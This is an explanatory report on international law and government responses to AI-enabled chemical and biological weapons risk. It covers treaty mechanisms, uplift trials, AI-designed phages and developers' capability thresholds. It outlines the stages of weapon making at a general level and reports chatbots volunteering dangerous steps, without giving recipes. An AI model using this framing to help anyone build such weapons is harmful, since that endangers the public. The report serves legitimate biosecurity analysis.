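# Government and international responses to AI-enabled chemical and biological weapons risk

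## What are the rules against chemical and biological weapons, and where does AI touch them?

Chemical weapons use toxic chemicals to kill, injure or incapacitate. Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms, such as bacteria and viruses, or toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. These weapons can target people, livestock or crops. International law forbids both chemical and biological weapons. Governments worry that artificial intelligence could help a state, a group or a single person make such a weapon faster or with less training. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's most senior disarmament official, said in October 2024 that converging technologies, including AI, can lower the barriers for terrorists and rogue states. She added, in remarks that Defense News reported, that the existing rules need to adapt.

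The rules against chemical and biological weapons are decades older than today's AI, and their drafters were thinking of arsenals, factories and shipments. How far the rules can also apply to software that answers questions depends on what making a weapon involves.

### From intention to weapon

A biological weapon generally has two parts, according to UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs: an agent, meaning the organism or toxin that does the harm, and a mechanism to deliver it. Much the same goes for a chemical weapon. (The word "agent" has a second life in computing, where an "AI agent" is software that carries out tasks with little supervision.)

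Making and using a chemical or biological weapon takes roughly six steps. Someone has to choose an agent, plan how to make it, acquire the materials, produce the agent, formulate it and deliver it to a target. Planning means choosing a method and working out what equipment, ingredients and skills it requires. Production means running chemical reactions or growing an organism, and formulation turns the raw product into something that survives storage and can spread. Real programmes are messier, since a failed batch sends people back to planning, but these steps are accurate enough to show where different kinds of help would matter.

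Choosing and planning are information work, which means reading, comparing and calculating. Production and formulation are laboratory work, which can fail in many ways. Acquisition is mostly commerce, and it is when the project first becomes visible to outsiders, because someone has to sell or ship something. Delivery is engineering and fieldwork, with some planning.

Written instructions carry only part of what a laboratory worker knows. The rest is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and often cannot put into words. An experienced technician, for example, can see that an experiment is going wrong well before the instruments confirm it. Much of the disagreement about AI is over how much this skill matters. If most would-be attackers fail because they lack information, an AI system that supplies it removes the main obstacle. The system helps much less if they fail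 because they lack skill, unless it can also coach them through failures or a machine can do the handling.

### Three kinds of AI tool

General language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text and answer questions on almost any subject. When developers connect them to a web browser, a programming environment or other software, they become AI agents in the computing sense and can carry out a chain of tasks. Hong Li of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the treaty against chemical weapons, said at the same 2024 event that such models may make it easier for terrorists or rogue states to find instructions. The concern is that someone without specialist training can ask a language model about any of the six steps.

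Biological design tools are narrower models, trained on biological data such as protein structures or genetic sequences to predict or design proteins, genomes and other biological material. Their output is of little use to a novice but potentially very useful to an expert, so the fear is more that a capable team could make a new agent than that more people could make a known one. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs talks on strengthening the treaty against biological weapons, opened a session in August 2026 by pointing to recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He spoke of both new security challenges and opportunities for medicine, according to Richard Guthrie's daily account of the talks, CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

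Some AI chemistry tools predict a molecule's properties, including its likely toxicity. Others plan syntheses, usually by retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from the desired molecule to ingredients the chemist can get. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a group of 15 specialists who spent 2025 studying the subject concluded that such tools are already reshaping chemical research, and that people could misuse them to design or modify toxic chemicals with less expertise and in less time. They also want the OPCW to use these tools to anticipate dangerous chemicals that no official list yet names.

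The three kinds of tool overlap, since an AI agent can operate a specialised tool for a user who would not know how. All of them produce only information, whether a text, a sequence, a number or a proposed route, and somebody still has to use it to make the physical material.

Automation could narrow this gap. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiment. Other laboratories also let software choose the next experiment. The OPCW specialists found automated laboratories mostly in advanced research settings, but saw them becoming more modular, more commercial and easier to run remotely. They worry partly about detection, because a project that relies less on skilled people might not show the signs analysts use to recognise a chemical weapons effort.

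### The instruments, from 1925 to 2004

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Most states have joined it, but it has no secretariat or inspectors. VERTIC (2025), a London organisation that specialises in checking treaties, describes it as a one-page contract between each party and every other. If one party broke the contract, the others were no longer bound by it toward that party. Because the Protocol belongs to the laws of war, it did not stop states that signed it from keeping their full stocks of these weapons.

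The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. It had 189 parties in 2026, according to UNODA. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified it, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. Parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. The treaty does not separately ban their use but reaffirms the Geneva Protocol's ban, according to the US-based Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*.

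The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has weak enforcement powers. No international organisation carries it out. It has only an Implementation Support Unit, a small office in Geneva that the parties expanded from three staff to four in 2022. Governments send the office yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. As of September 2025, the most reports submitted for any year was 113, from about three in five parties. These figures come from the office's own background paper on the treaty (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025). A government that suspects another of cheating can consult that government or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can veto an investigation. Negotiators tried during the 1990s to strengthen the treaty with a binding protocol, but the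 effort collapsed in 2001.

Guthrie, who has followed the BWC's meetings for many years, notes that biological weapons did not spread in the way many commentators expected, and he gives the treaty a major part of the credit. Nobody can test that claim directly, because it depends on what would have happened without the treaty, but the absence of widespread biological arsenals after half a century at least counts in its favour.

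In 1984 a UN mission investigated Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran, which breached the Geneva Protocol. After it became clear that Iraq had bought much of what it needed from the international chemical industry, several governments began requiring export licences for certain chemicals. Buyers exploited differences between countries' licensing rules, so Australia proposed that the governments coordinate. *Australia Group (AG)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, traces this history. The resulting Australia Group first met in June 1985 with 15 members, and in the early 1990s it extended its work to biological items.

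The Australia Group now has 42 member countries plus the European Union. India, the newest member, joined in 2018, and China is not a member. The group is informal, works by consensus and places no legally binding obligations on its members. They agree common lists of chemicals, organisms, equipment and related technology, and each government decides which exports to license or refuse. Many countries outside the group also use the lists. At the group's June 2026 meeting, participants discussed AI and "noted both its benefits and risks", according to the chair's statement from the Australia Group (2026), which records no decision on AI.

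The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took effect on 29 April 1997 and is by far the strongest of these instruments. The Arms Control Association lists 193 parties; Israel has signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. Like the BWC, the CWC defines a weapon by the purpose for which somebody holds a substance, a rule called the general-purpose criterion. It also has an organisation with inspectors, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which the BWC lacks. Governments must declare their dealings in chemicals listed in three Schedules, which range from substances with little or no peaceful use to ones that industry makes in bulk. OPCW inspectors visit declared sites to check these declarations.

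By August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 inspections of chemical industry in more than 80 countries, and possessor states had destroyed all 72,304 tons of their declared chemical weapons. These totals appear in the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. Any party can also demand a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice anywhere in another party's territory, though no party had done so in 28 years. The state under suspicion cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the visit.

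Syria shows the limits of even this system. It joined the CWC in 2013 and declared an arsenal, and by January 2016 the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything it had declared. But the inspectors could never establish that the declaration was complete. They documented repeated chemical attacks after Syria joined, and in some cases identified the Syrian armed forces as the attackers. In May 2026, well over a year after the Assad government fell, the OPCW's Director-General reported a significant find of undeclared munitions, chemicals and equipment. Routine inspections check only what a government declares. A government can hide even bulky physical items for years, and design work on a computer would leave inspectors much less to find.

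All of these instruments address governments. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), adopted on 28 April 2004, deals with non-State actors (people or bodies acting without a state's lawful authority). The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind every member state, including those that never joined the BWC or the CWC. States may not support any non-State actor that seeks nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that prohibit such actors from making, acquiring, developing or using these weapons, or from attempting, assisting or financing any of this. They must also control the relevant materials at home and at the border.

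Two definitions in a footnote to the resolution affect how it applies to AI and related technology. "Related materials" include technology as well as goods, but only technology that a treaty, an international arrangement or a national control list already covers. The resolution therefore applies to AI models only if a government or group of governments has listed them. "Means of delivery" covers missiles, rockets and unmanned systems specially designed for these weapons. This wording excludes ordinary commercial drones, although Hong Li warned in 2024 that people could easily adapt cheap ones to deliver such weapons.

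National governments are responsible for enforcing Resolution 1540. A Security Council committee, whose mandate runs to 30 November 2032, reports on how states carry it out (UNODA, *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*). The committee has no inspectors, and the resolution sets no penalty for a state that does nothing. The committee's 2016 review found more national measures than five years earlier. It also found that many states still had gaps in securing dangerous materials and that scientific and technological advances were raising the risk, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance*.

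### Who can act at each step

With these powers, governments can do most at the middle of the six steps, where they can license goods, stop shipments and, for chemicals, inspect plants. The OPCW also monitors trade in scheduled chemicals for signs of diversion, according to its *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026). AI contributes most at the first two steps, which involve working with information. The prohibitions apply there too, but a private person who is only reading and planning does little that authorities could notice, and they can enforce national criminal law only once somebody has noticed.

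| Step | Kind of work | What AI can supply | Who can act, and on what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an agent | Information | Explanations, predicted properties, new designs | The BWC and CWC bind states not to develop weapons. Police and courts can act against individuals under the national laws that Resolution 1540 requires. |
| Planning | Information | Methods, proposed synthesis routes, answers to follow-up questions | The same treaties and national laws. Australia Group members can also license exports of listed technology and software. |
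| Acquiring materials | Commerce | Advice | Australia Group members license exports of listed chemicals, organisms and equipment. The OPCW monitors trade in scheduled chemicals. Customs services enforce border controls under Resolution 1540. |
| Production | Laboratory | Troubleshooting, control of automated equipment | Chemical: OPCW inspectors visit declared sites, and any CWC party can demand a challenge inspection. Biological: no inspectors; states file yearly reports and can complain to the Security Council. |
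| Formulation | Laboratory | Troubleshooting, predicted properties | As for production. Australia Group members also license exports of listed equipment. |
| Delivery | Engineering and fieldwork | Advice, modelling | The Geneva Protocol forbids use in war. The OPCW investigates alleged chemical attacks, and the UN Secretary-General can investigate both chemical and biological ones. Resolution 1540 covers specially designed delivery systems. |

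## How much does AI help someone make a chemical or biological weapon?

AI already helps a good deal with choosing and planning, which are information work. The evidence that it helps with laboratory work is weaker, and the best evidence comes from models more than a year old. Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning how much AI increases a person's chance of success compared with using only the other resources they already have. An alarming answer from a chatbot provides no uplift if a search engine would have found the same information.

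Researchers can't ask people to build weapons, so they measure uplift indirectly. They examine what a model can design, test it with exam questions, or ask volunteers to do harmless laboratory work that resembles the dangerous work.

### Toxic molecules on a computer

The first experiment to draw wide attention was in chemistry. The organisers of an international conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, how someone might misuse drug-discovery software. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* recounts how the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, and one of its scientists, Fabio Urbina, tried it on their own program. The program proposes new molecules and normally gives lower scores to those it predicts are toxic, but Ekins and Urbina changed it to favour toxic ones.

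Researchers used drug-discovery AI to generate 40,000 molecules in under six hours, according to Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, reports that many of the molecules had a higher predicted toxicity than one of the deadliest known nerve agents. The output included both known chemical weapons and new molecules.

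The team did not make any of these molecules. The software estimates toxicity from data about other molecules, and its estimates become less reliable the more a new molecule differs from them. A chemist would still have to work out how to make the substance, obtain the ingredients and avoid being poisoned while making it. The product would also have to stay stable in storage, and only testing could show whether it was as toxic as predicted.

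In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) dismissed the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons as an "unreasonable spectre", because plenty of them already exist. This is a good objection for terrorists, who could use a known substance just as well, but a weaker one for a state that wants a chemical missing from official lists. Governments still took notice of the work. In July 2024, Ekins presented it at a US government seminar, in a talk called *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security* (2024).

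Later systems have done some of the steps that Urbina's team did not. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes two, ChemCrow and Coscientist, which used the language model GPT-4 to plan chemical reactions and run them on automated equipment. But no published trial seems to have measured whether AI helps people make toxic chemicals in a laboratory, so most of what governments know about uplift comes from biology.

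### Exams and written plans

Early studies found little evidence that AI helps people plan biological attacks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tested 100 people on planning tasks and found that using GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over using the internet alone, too small to rule out chance. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, compared attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Chan and colleagues summarise both studies, which date from when GPT-4 was among the best models available.

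In 2025, an AI model outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting virus experiments written by SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The questions test knowledge that people mostly learn by working in a lab. About three dozen expert virologists, each answering questions in their own field, averaged 22.1%, while the leading model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%. It beat 94% of the experts, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that more recent models have scored between 55% and 61%, about the level of a team of top virologists.

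When a model is tested on a written question, the person who wrote it has already noticed which details matter, described them correctly and left out the rest. A beginner looking at a cloudy flask may manage none of this. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices with access to language models on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. They were 4.16 times as accurate as novices who had only the internet. On the virology test, however, they scored just 28%, well below what the best models score by themselves. People get much less out of a model's knowledge when they don't know what to ask or which answer to believe.

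Some experts find chatbots' answers frightening. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, told the New York Times that a chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". The companies replied that such answers repeat public information and do not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). That reply does not fully address Relman's point that the chatbot volunteered steps he had not asked about, since a person using a search engine has to think of the question first. These conversations had no comparison group, so they cannot show how much a would-be attacker gains.

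### Novices in a laboratory

The most informative study took place in the summer of 2025, when Active Site, another non-profit in Cambridge, put beginners in a real laboratory for eight weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a randomised controlled trial with 153 participants, most of them undergraduates. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group received any training in technique.

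The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. The middle three made up the core sequence, which stood in for building a virus from its genetic code. Four people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five without AI (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

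Other results slightly favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The researchers also combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling. Because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

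Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. That makes sense if the hard part was seeing what a healthy dish of cells looks like. The models also made mistakes. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

The outcome surprised most of the specialists who had tried to predict it. The specialists and a group of skilled forecasters had expected, on average, that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. METR, one of whose researchers helped run the trial, reports that several people then lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

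### Why the 2025 trial does not settle the matter

So few people finished the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. "No significant difference" therefore means that the researchers could not tell whether AI helped. However, the interval makes a very large effect unlikely, at least for the models, tasks and users in the trial.

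The models have changed since the trial, and a reanalysis published by SecureBio and RAND in November 2026 suggests that this matters. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague reviewed participants' chats and notebooks from the DNA-assembly task. Success depended on choosing the right pieces from a set, which is done on a computer and needs no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that the rest lacked manual skill. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 had both the right pieces and the right method. The 12 successes are 41% of that group, compared with 21% of the original 56.

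The paper also reports that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. This is good evidence that the 2025 result is dated. It doesn't show how well novices would do today, because nobody repeated the laboratory work, and the 29 who got the computer problem right may simply have been the more able participants.

Other features of the trial could have made its result higher or lower than it would be in a real attempt. The volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy anything or hide what they were doing. But they could work only in four-hour sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, whereas a determined person would probably use the tools better.

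No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published by November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), released that month, gives results on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test but cautions that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. METR suggests running laboratory trials about twice a year, but the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers launched four leading models while the volunteers were working. At that pace, governments will usually base decisions on evidence about older models.

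### Viruses designed by AI

Biological design tools help experts more than novices. In 2025 scientists at Stanford and the non-profit Arc Institute reported that they had used two such tools, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write the complete genomes of bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people. *Science* published the work on 6 August 2026. Eleven days later, the chair of the talks on the Biological Weapons Convention told delegates about AI-designed viruses.

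Evo 1 and Evo 2 work rather like chatbots but predict genetic sequences instead of words. *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time* (Ozkan, 2026) describes how scientists gave them extra training on about 14,000 genomes from one family of phages, generated thousands of candidates and picked the most promising. They then had nearly 300 genomes made and tested them. Sixteen worked, a little over 5%. Some killed bacteria better than the natural phage the designs were based on. This interests doctors because phages might treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

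The experiment shows that AI can write a whole working genome, but this is far from making a weapon against people. The scientists had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, according to Financial Express' *Scientists design AI viruses unknown in nature*, and they worked from one of the best-studied phages in biology. Chan and colleagues note in their review that a second team found Evo 2 produces working phages only when their sequences are close to known ones. A dangerous virus would also have to infect people, spread between them and make them ill, and no published study has used AI to design a new human pathogen and shown that it works.

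Still, a 5% success rate was enough for the phage team, because they could make and test hundreds of designs in a good laboratory. A skilled and well-funded group could tolerate the same failure rate. According to Watson's *KI-generierte Viren funktionieren im Labor*, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University warned in the same issue of *Science* that no rules yet guarantee the safe handling of AI-designed viruses.

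### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Sceptics think that would-be attackers fail mostly because they lack tacit knowledge, materials and a working team, none of which a text can provide. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, makes a similar argument in Hindustan Times, saying that putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus is not enough.

Their best-known example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult. It had plenty of money, trained scientists and its own laboratories, and in the early 1990s it tried repeatedly to make and spread biological weapons. As far as anyone knows, these attempts killed nobody. The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Its nerve agent attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about twenty people and injured thousands, but even in Tokyo the agent was impure and the cult used a crude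 method to spread it.

Aum Shinrikyo's experience suggests that recipes and money are not enough. It is less clear whether it also suggests that AI would be of little help. Some of the cult's failures came from poor technical choices, which good advice might have corrected. But haste, secrecy and disorder inside the group also did damage, and a chatbot could have done little about those.

SecureBio's *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock, Mak and four co-authors, is the fullest reply to the sceptics. It argues that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. It estimates that a beginner can learn basic techniques in days with a teacher and weeks without one. Running a whole procedure takes weeks to months, and only diagnosing a failure that nobody has written about takes years. The paper claims that the simplest route to causing harm needs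 only the easier skills, and notes that thousands of school and university students learn these every year.

Students have teachers and laboratories that other people maintain. Participants in the 2025 trial had no teacher, and the results partly support both sides. More than half of the internet-only group learned to keep cells alive, which the organisers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. However, about 94% of all participants had not completed the core sequence after eight weeks. Basic skills seem easier to learn than sceptics suppose, but doing several procedures correctly is much harder than doing one.

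The other part of the reply is that robots can do some of the work that otherwise takes hands-on skill. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three computer-based tasks, including writing instructions for a laboratory robot and designing pieces of DNA for assembly. Every agent did better than the median expert. In three laboratory checks, a robot following a model's instructions assembled the intended DNA, the kind of task most of the novices had failed. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, another system, which uses AI and a two-armed robot to grow cells about as well as people do by hand.

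The demonstrations took place in research laboratories whose staff could buy, set up and repair the machines. A lone amateur would have to do the same or find a company willing to do the work. Materials also remain an obstacle. AI cannot supply them, although it may help a buyer get past DNA suppliers' checks.

### Novices, skilled groups and states

Uplift depends on who is using the AI, so a single figure would hide important differences. A novice has the most to learn and so can gain the most in relative terms, but a small improvement for someone who already has the skills may matter more. Suppose, for illustration, that AI triples a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 and raises a skilled team's chance from 20% to 25%. The novice's relative gain is far larger, but it amounts to only 0.02 percentage points, compared with 5 for the team. The total risk also depends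 on how many novices and skilled teams would try.

At least one proper laboratory trial has tested how much AI helps novices, but no comparable trial has covered organised groups or insiders. Organised groups can pool their skills, share equipment and act on better information. Insiders, a category Chan and colleagues add, already have a laboratory and permission to use it. These trials are missing partly because teams of experts are harder to recruit and the research itself could be dangerous. Indirect evidence suggests that AI gives such people real help. Over several rounds of experiments run by OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, GPT-5 suggested changes to a common procedure for copying DNA, and the procedure's efficiency rose 79-fold. The procedure was harmless, but anybody who works with DNA could use that sort of help. Anthropic reported in 2026 that biologists with doctorates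 wrote better plans for a biological catastrophe with a model than with the internet alone, though none of the plans was fully workable.

For a century, states have had the scientists, money and secure sites to build these weapons without AI. AI can mainly help them design and test weapons faster and find new ones, such as molecules that are not on any control list. Their programmes are secret, so outsiders know very little about how much AI helps them.

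### What the developers have declared

AI companies have had to decide on safeguards before this evidence was available. Several define levels of dangerous capability in advance and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. OpenAI has treated its most capable models as "High" in biology since July 2025, when the volunteers in the Active Site trial were still in the laboratory. "High" means that a model could give real help to a novice with some technical background who wants to make a known biological threat.

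The declaration and the trial can both be right. The trial was designed to find proof that AI helps, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule it out, Hindustan Times reports. Exams had provided that reassurance while models scored below experts, but METR observes that they stopped providing it once models scored higher.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not its threshold for novel ones. Known weapons are the main concern with novices and small groups, while novel weapons would take expertise found mostly in skilled teams and states. Anthropic and OpenAI each set their own thresholds and decide whether their models have reached them.

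## Do the treaties already forbid weapons work done with AI?

Yes, the treaties forbid it for any state that has joined them. Neither the CWC nor the BWC mentions AI, but both define a weapon by its intended purpose, so it doesn't matter whether a chemist or a computer program came up with it. The law is less certain about the software that helped design a weapon and the company that supplied the software. A ban also doesn't ensure that anyone will detect a weapon.

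### The general-purpose criterion

Article II of the CWC defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. The definition covers all such chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production", and would include many medicines and cleaning products. Toxic chemicals and their ingredients count as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons.

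The condition about types and quantities lets investigators check an owner's stated purpose against what the owner holds. A research laboratory can explain a few milligrams of a nerve agent much more easily than a tonne.

Article I of the BWC similarly covers microbes, other biological agents and toxins, whatever their origin, when their types and quantities have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The members have repeatedly confirmed that this wording covers scientific advances. The BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* from a meeting in the 1990s extends it to agents "naturally or artificially created or altered, as well as their components". In 2016 the members agreed that Article I also applies to developments in "other fields of science relevant to the convention", as the British minister Alan Duncan (2017) reported to Parliament in *Written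 Statements*. Article I therefore covers a virus whose genome an AI model wrote just as it covers a natural one.

*The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest legal argument for this reading. It covers laboratory-made DNA and RNA, but most of its reasoning also applies to AI. Under the general rules of treaty interpretation, words take their ordinary meaning in light of the treaty's purpose, and the BWC's stated purpose is to "exclude completely" the use of biological agents as weapons. Lawyers also read broad, open-ended terms as covering later technology. The International Court of Justice took a similar approach in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, when it applied the laws of war to all weapons regardless of their technology.

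Both treaties forbid states to "develop" these weapons as well as to produce, acquire or stockpile them, and AI contributes most to development. Neither treaty defines "develop". On a natural reading, a government that tells its scientists to use an AI model to search for a new nerve agent, intending to use the result as a weapon, is developing a weapon even before lab work begins.

### A new molecule on no schedule

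Suppose that a model proposes a molecule it predicts to be extremely toxic, and a government decides to make it as a weapon. The molecule is on none of the CWC's three Schedules. (It might be less new in law than in chemistry, because some entries cover whole families of molecules, including many that nobody has made. Assume that this one falls outside them all.)

The government breaks the treaty as soon as it starts work. The OPCW states that the general-purpose criterion covers any chemical intended for weapons, whether or not the treaty lists it. But the Schedules decide most of what the government must report and what inspectors routinely see, and here they have no effect:

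- **Declarations.** Members must declare sites that make more than 100 grams a year of a Schedule 1 chemical, the most tightly controlled kind. Some checks also apply to plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, as India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Fundamental Provisions* explains, but these are meant for industry. The lowest threshold is 30 tonnes a year, or 300,000 times as much.
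- **Routine inspections.** Inspectors visit sites that governments have declared, so they have no reason to visit this one.
- **Transfers.** The CWC restricts trade in scheduled chemicals, especially with countries outside the treaty. Those restrictions do not apply to an unlisted molecule, although giving it to anyone as a weapon is still illegal.

Under Article II, a plant that makes an unlisted chemical can still count as a chemical weapons production facility, which members must declare, if the chemical could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year. However, the definition excludes plants that can make less than a tonne a year, and a government with a larger secret plant would have to declare its own violation. Another member could still demand a challenge inspection, which does not depend on the Schedules, but it would need some grounds for suspicion.

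A terrorist group that made the same molecule would be committing a crime in any country that had properly implemented the treaty. But the authorities would be no more likely to notice the work, and if the group could make the molecule from unlisted ingredients, its purchases might not alert anyone either.

### Why the Schedules cannot keep up

Members can add a chemical to the Schedules without amending the main treaty. A member proposes the change, the OPCW's Director-General evaluates it and the Executive Council makes a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no member objects within 90 days, it is approved. If a member objects, the annual conference of all members decides. Approved changes normally take effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the members.

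The members first changed the Schedules after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The attackers used a nerve agent that no Schedule listed. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed one set of additions, and Russia proposed another. The conference adopted both in November 2019, about 20 months after the attack, and they took effect in June 2020. This was a fairly easy case, because chemists had known about this class of agent for years and the attackers had just used one.

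Urbina's team showed how quickly software can propose toxic molecules, and Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* argues that AI could overwhelm the listing process. But a faster process would not help much. The Schedule 1 criteria in the OPCW's guide to the Schedules (2019) include whether anyone has developed or used the chemical as a weapon and whether it has a high potential for such use. A computed toxicity score is weak evidence of either. An official list of the most promising candidates would also help anyone looking for a weapon.

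Listing families of molecules is more practical, and several of the 2019 additions do this. But a family broad enough to cover most of what a model might generate would also cover drugs and pesticides, whose makers would then have to file declarations and accept inspections.

### Software, model weights and data

An AI model is almost certainly not itself a weapon under the CWC. Article II covers toxic chemicals, munitions and devices designed to release them, and equipment "specifically designed for use directly in connection with the employment" of those munitions and devices. A model is a set of weights, the numbers it learned in training, so it is neither a chemical nor a munition. "Employment" means firing or releasing the weapon. Software that an army wrote to control the release of a toxic chemical from a drone might therefore qualify, but the treaty leaves open whether "equipment"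 includes software. A program that designs molecules would not qualify, even if its makers had trained it to design only poisons.

The BWC leads to a similar answer. Article I covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use" biological agents for hostile purposes, but a biological design tool helps create agents rather than use them.

A file containing the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus is harder to classify. BWC members regard the components of an agent as covered, and Alexanian and colleagues argue that this includes synthetic DNA and RNA destined for a weapon. But DNA is a physical substance, while the file is closer to a set of instructions. Treating the file as a component would extend the treaty to information that scientists publish and share every day. The purpose test would protect most of those scientists, but it seems unlikely that governments agreed to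 cover such information by using the word "components".

The legal status of a model or dataset matters less for a state with a weapons programme than for everyone else. A state that trains a model in order to design weapons is developing weapons, whatever the status of the file. But because a model or dataset is not itself a weapon, neither treaty requires anyone to declare it, destroy it or keep it from being copied.

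### When a company's model answers a dangerous question

Under Article I(1)(d) of the CWC, members may not assist, encourage or induce anyone, in any way, to do what the treaty prohibits. The BWC's equivalent is narrower. Article III forbids members to transfer biological weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", but its ban on assistance covers only states, groups of states and international organisations. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* summarises it as a ban on helping "anyone", which is broader than the treaty's wording.

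The 2011 BWC Review Conference reaffirmed that Article III is comprehensive enough to cover any recipient of a transfer, including those at "sub-national levels". On a strict reading, though, giving advice to a terrorist might not count as transferring anything listed in Article I. Article IV and Security Council Resolution 1540 still oblige governments to act against private weapon-makers, and the resolution also obliges them to act against those who help.

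Only states are parties to the two treaties, so a company cannot break them, but it can break the national laws they require. Under Article VII of the CWC (text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), each member must prohibit "natural and legal persons", meaning people and organisations such as companies, from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do. Each member must also set criminal penalties for violations. Assistance is one of the forbidden acts, so an AI developer could in principle commit the offence.

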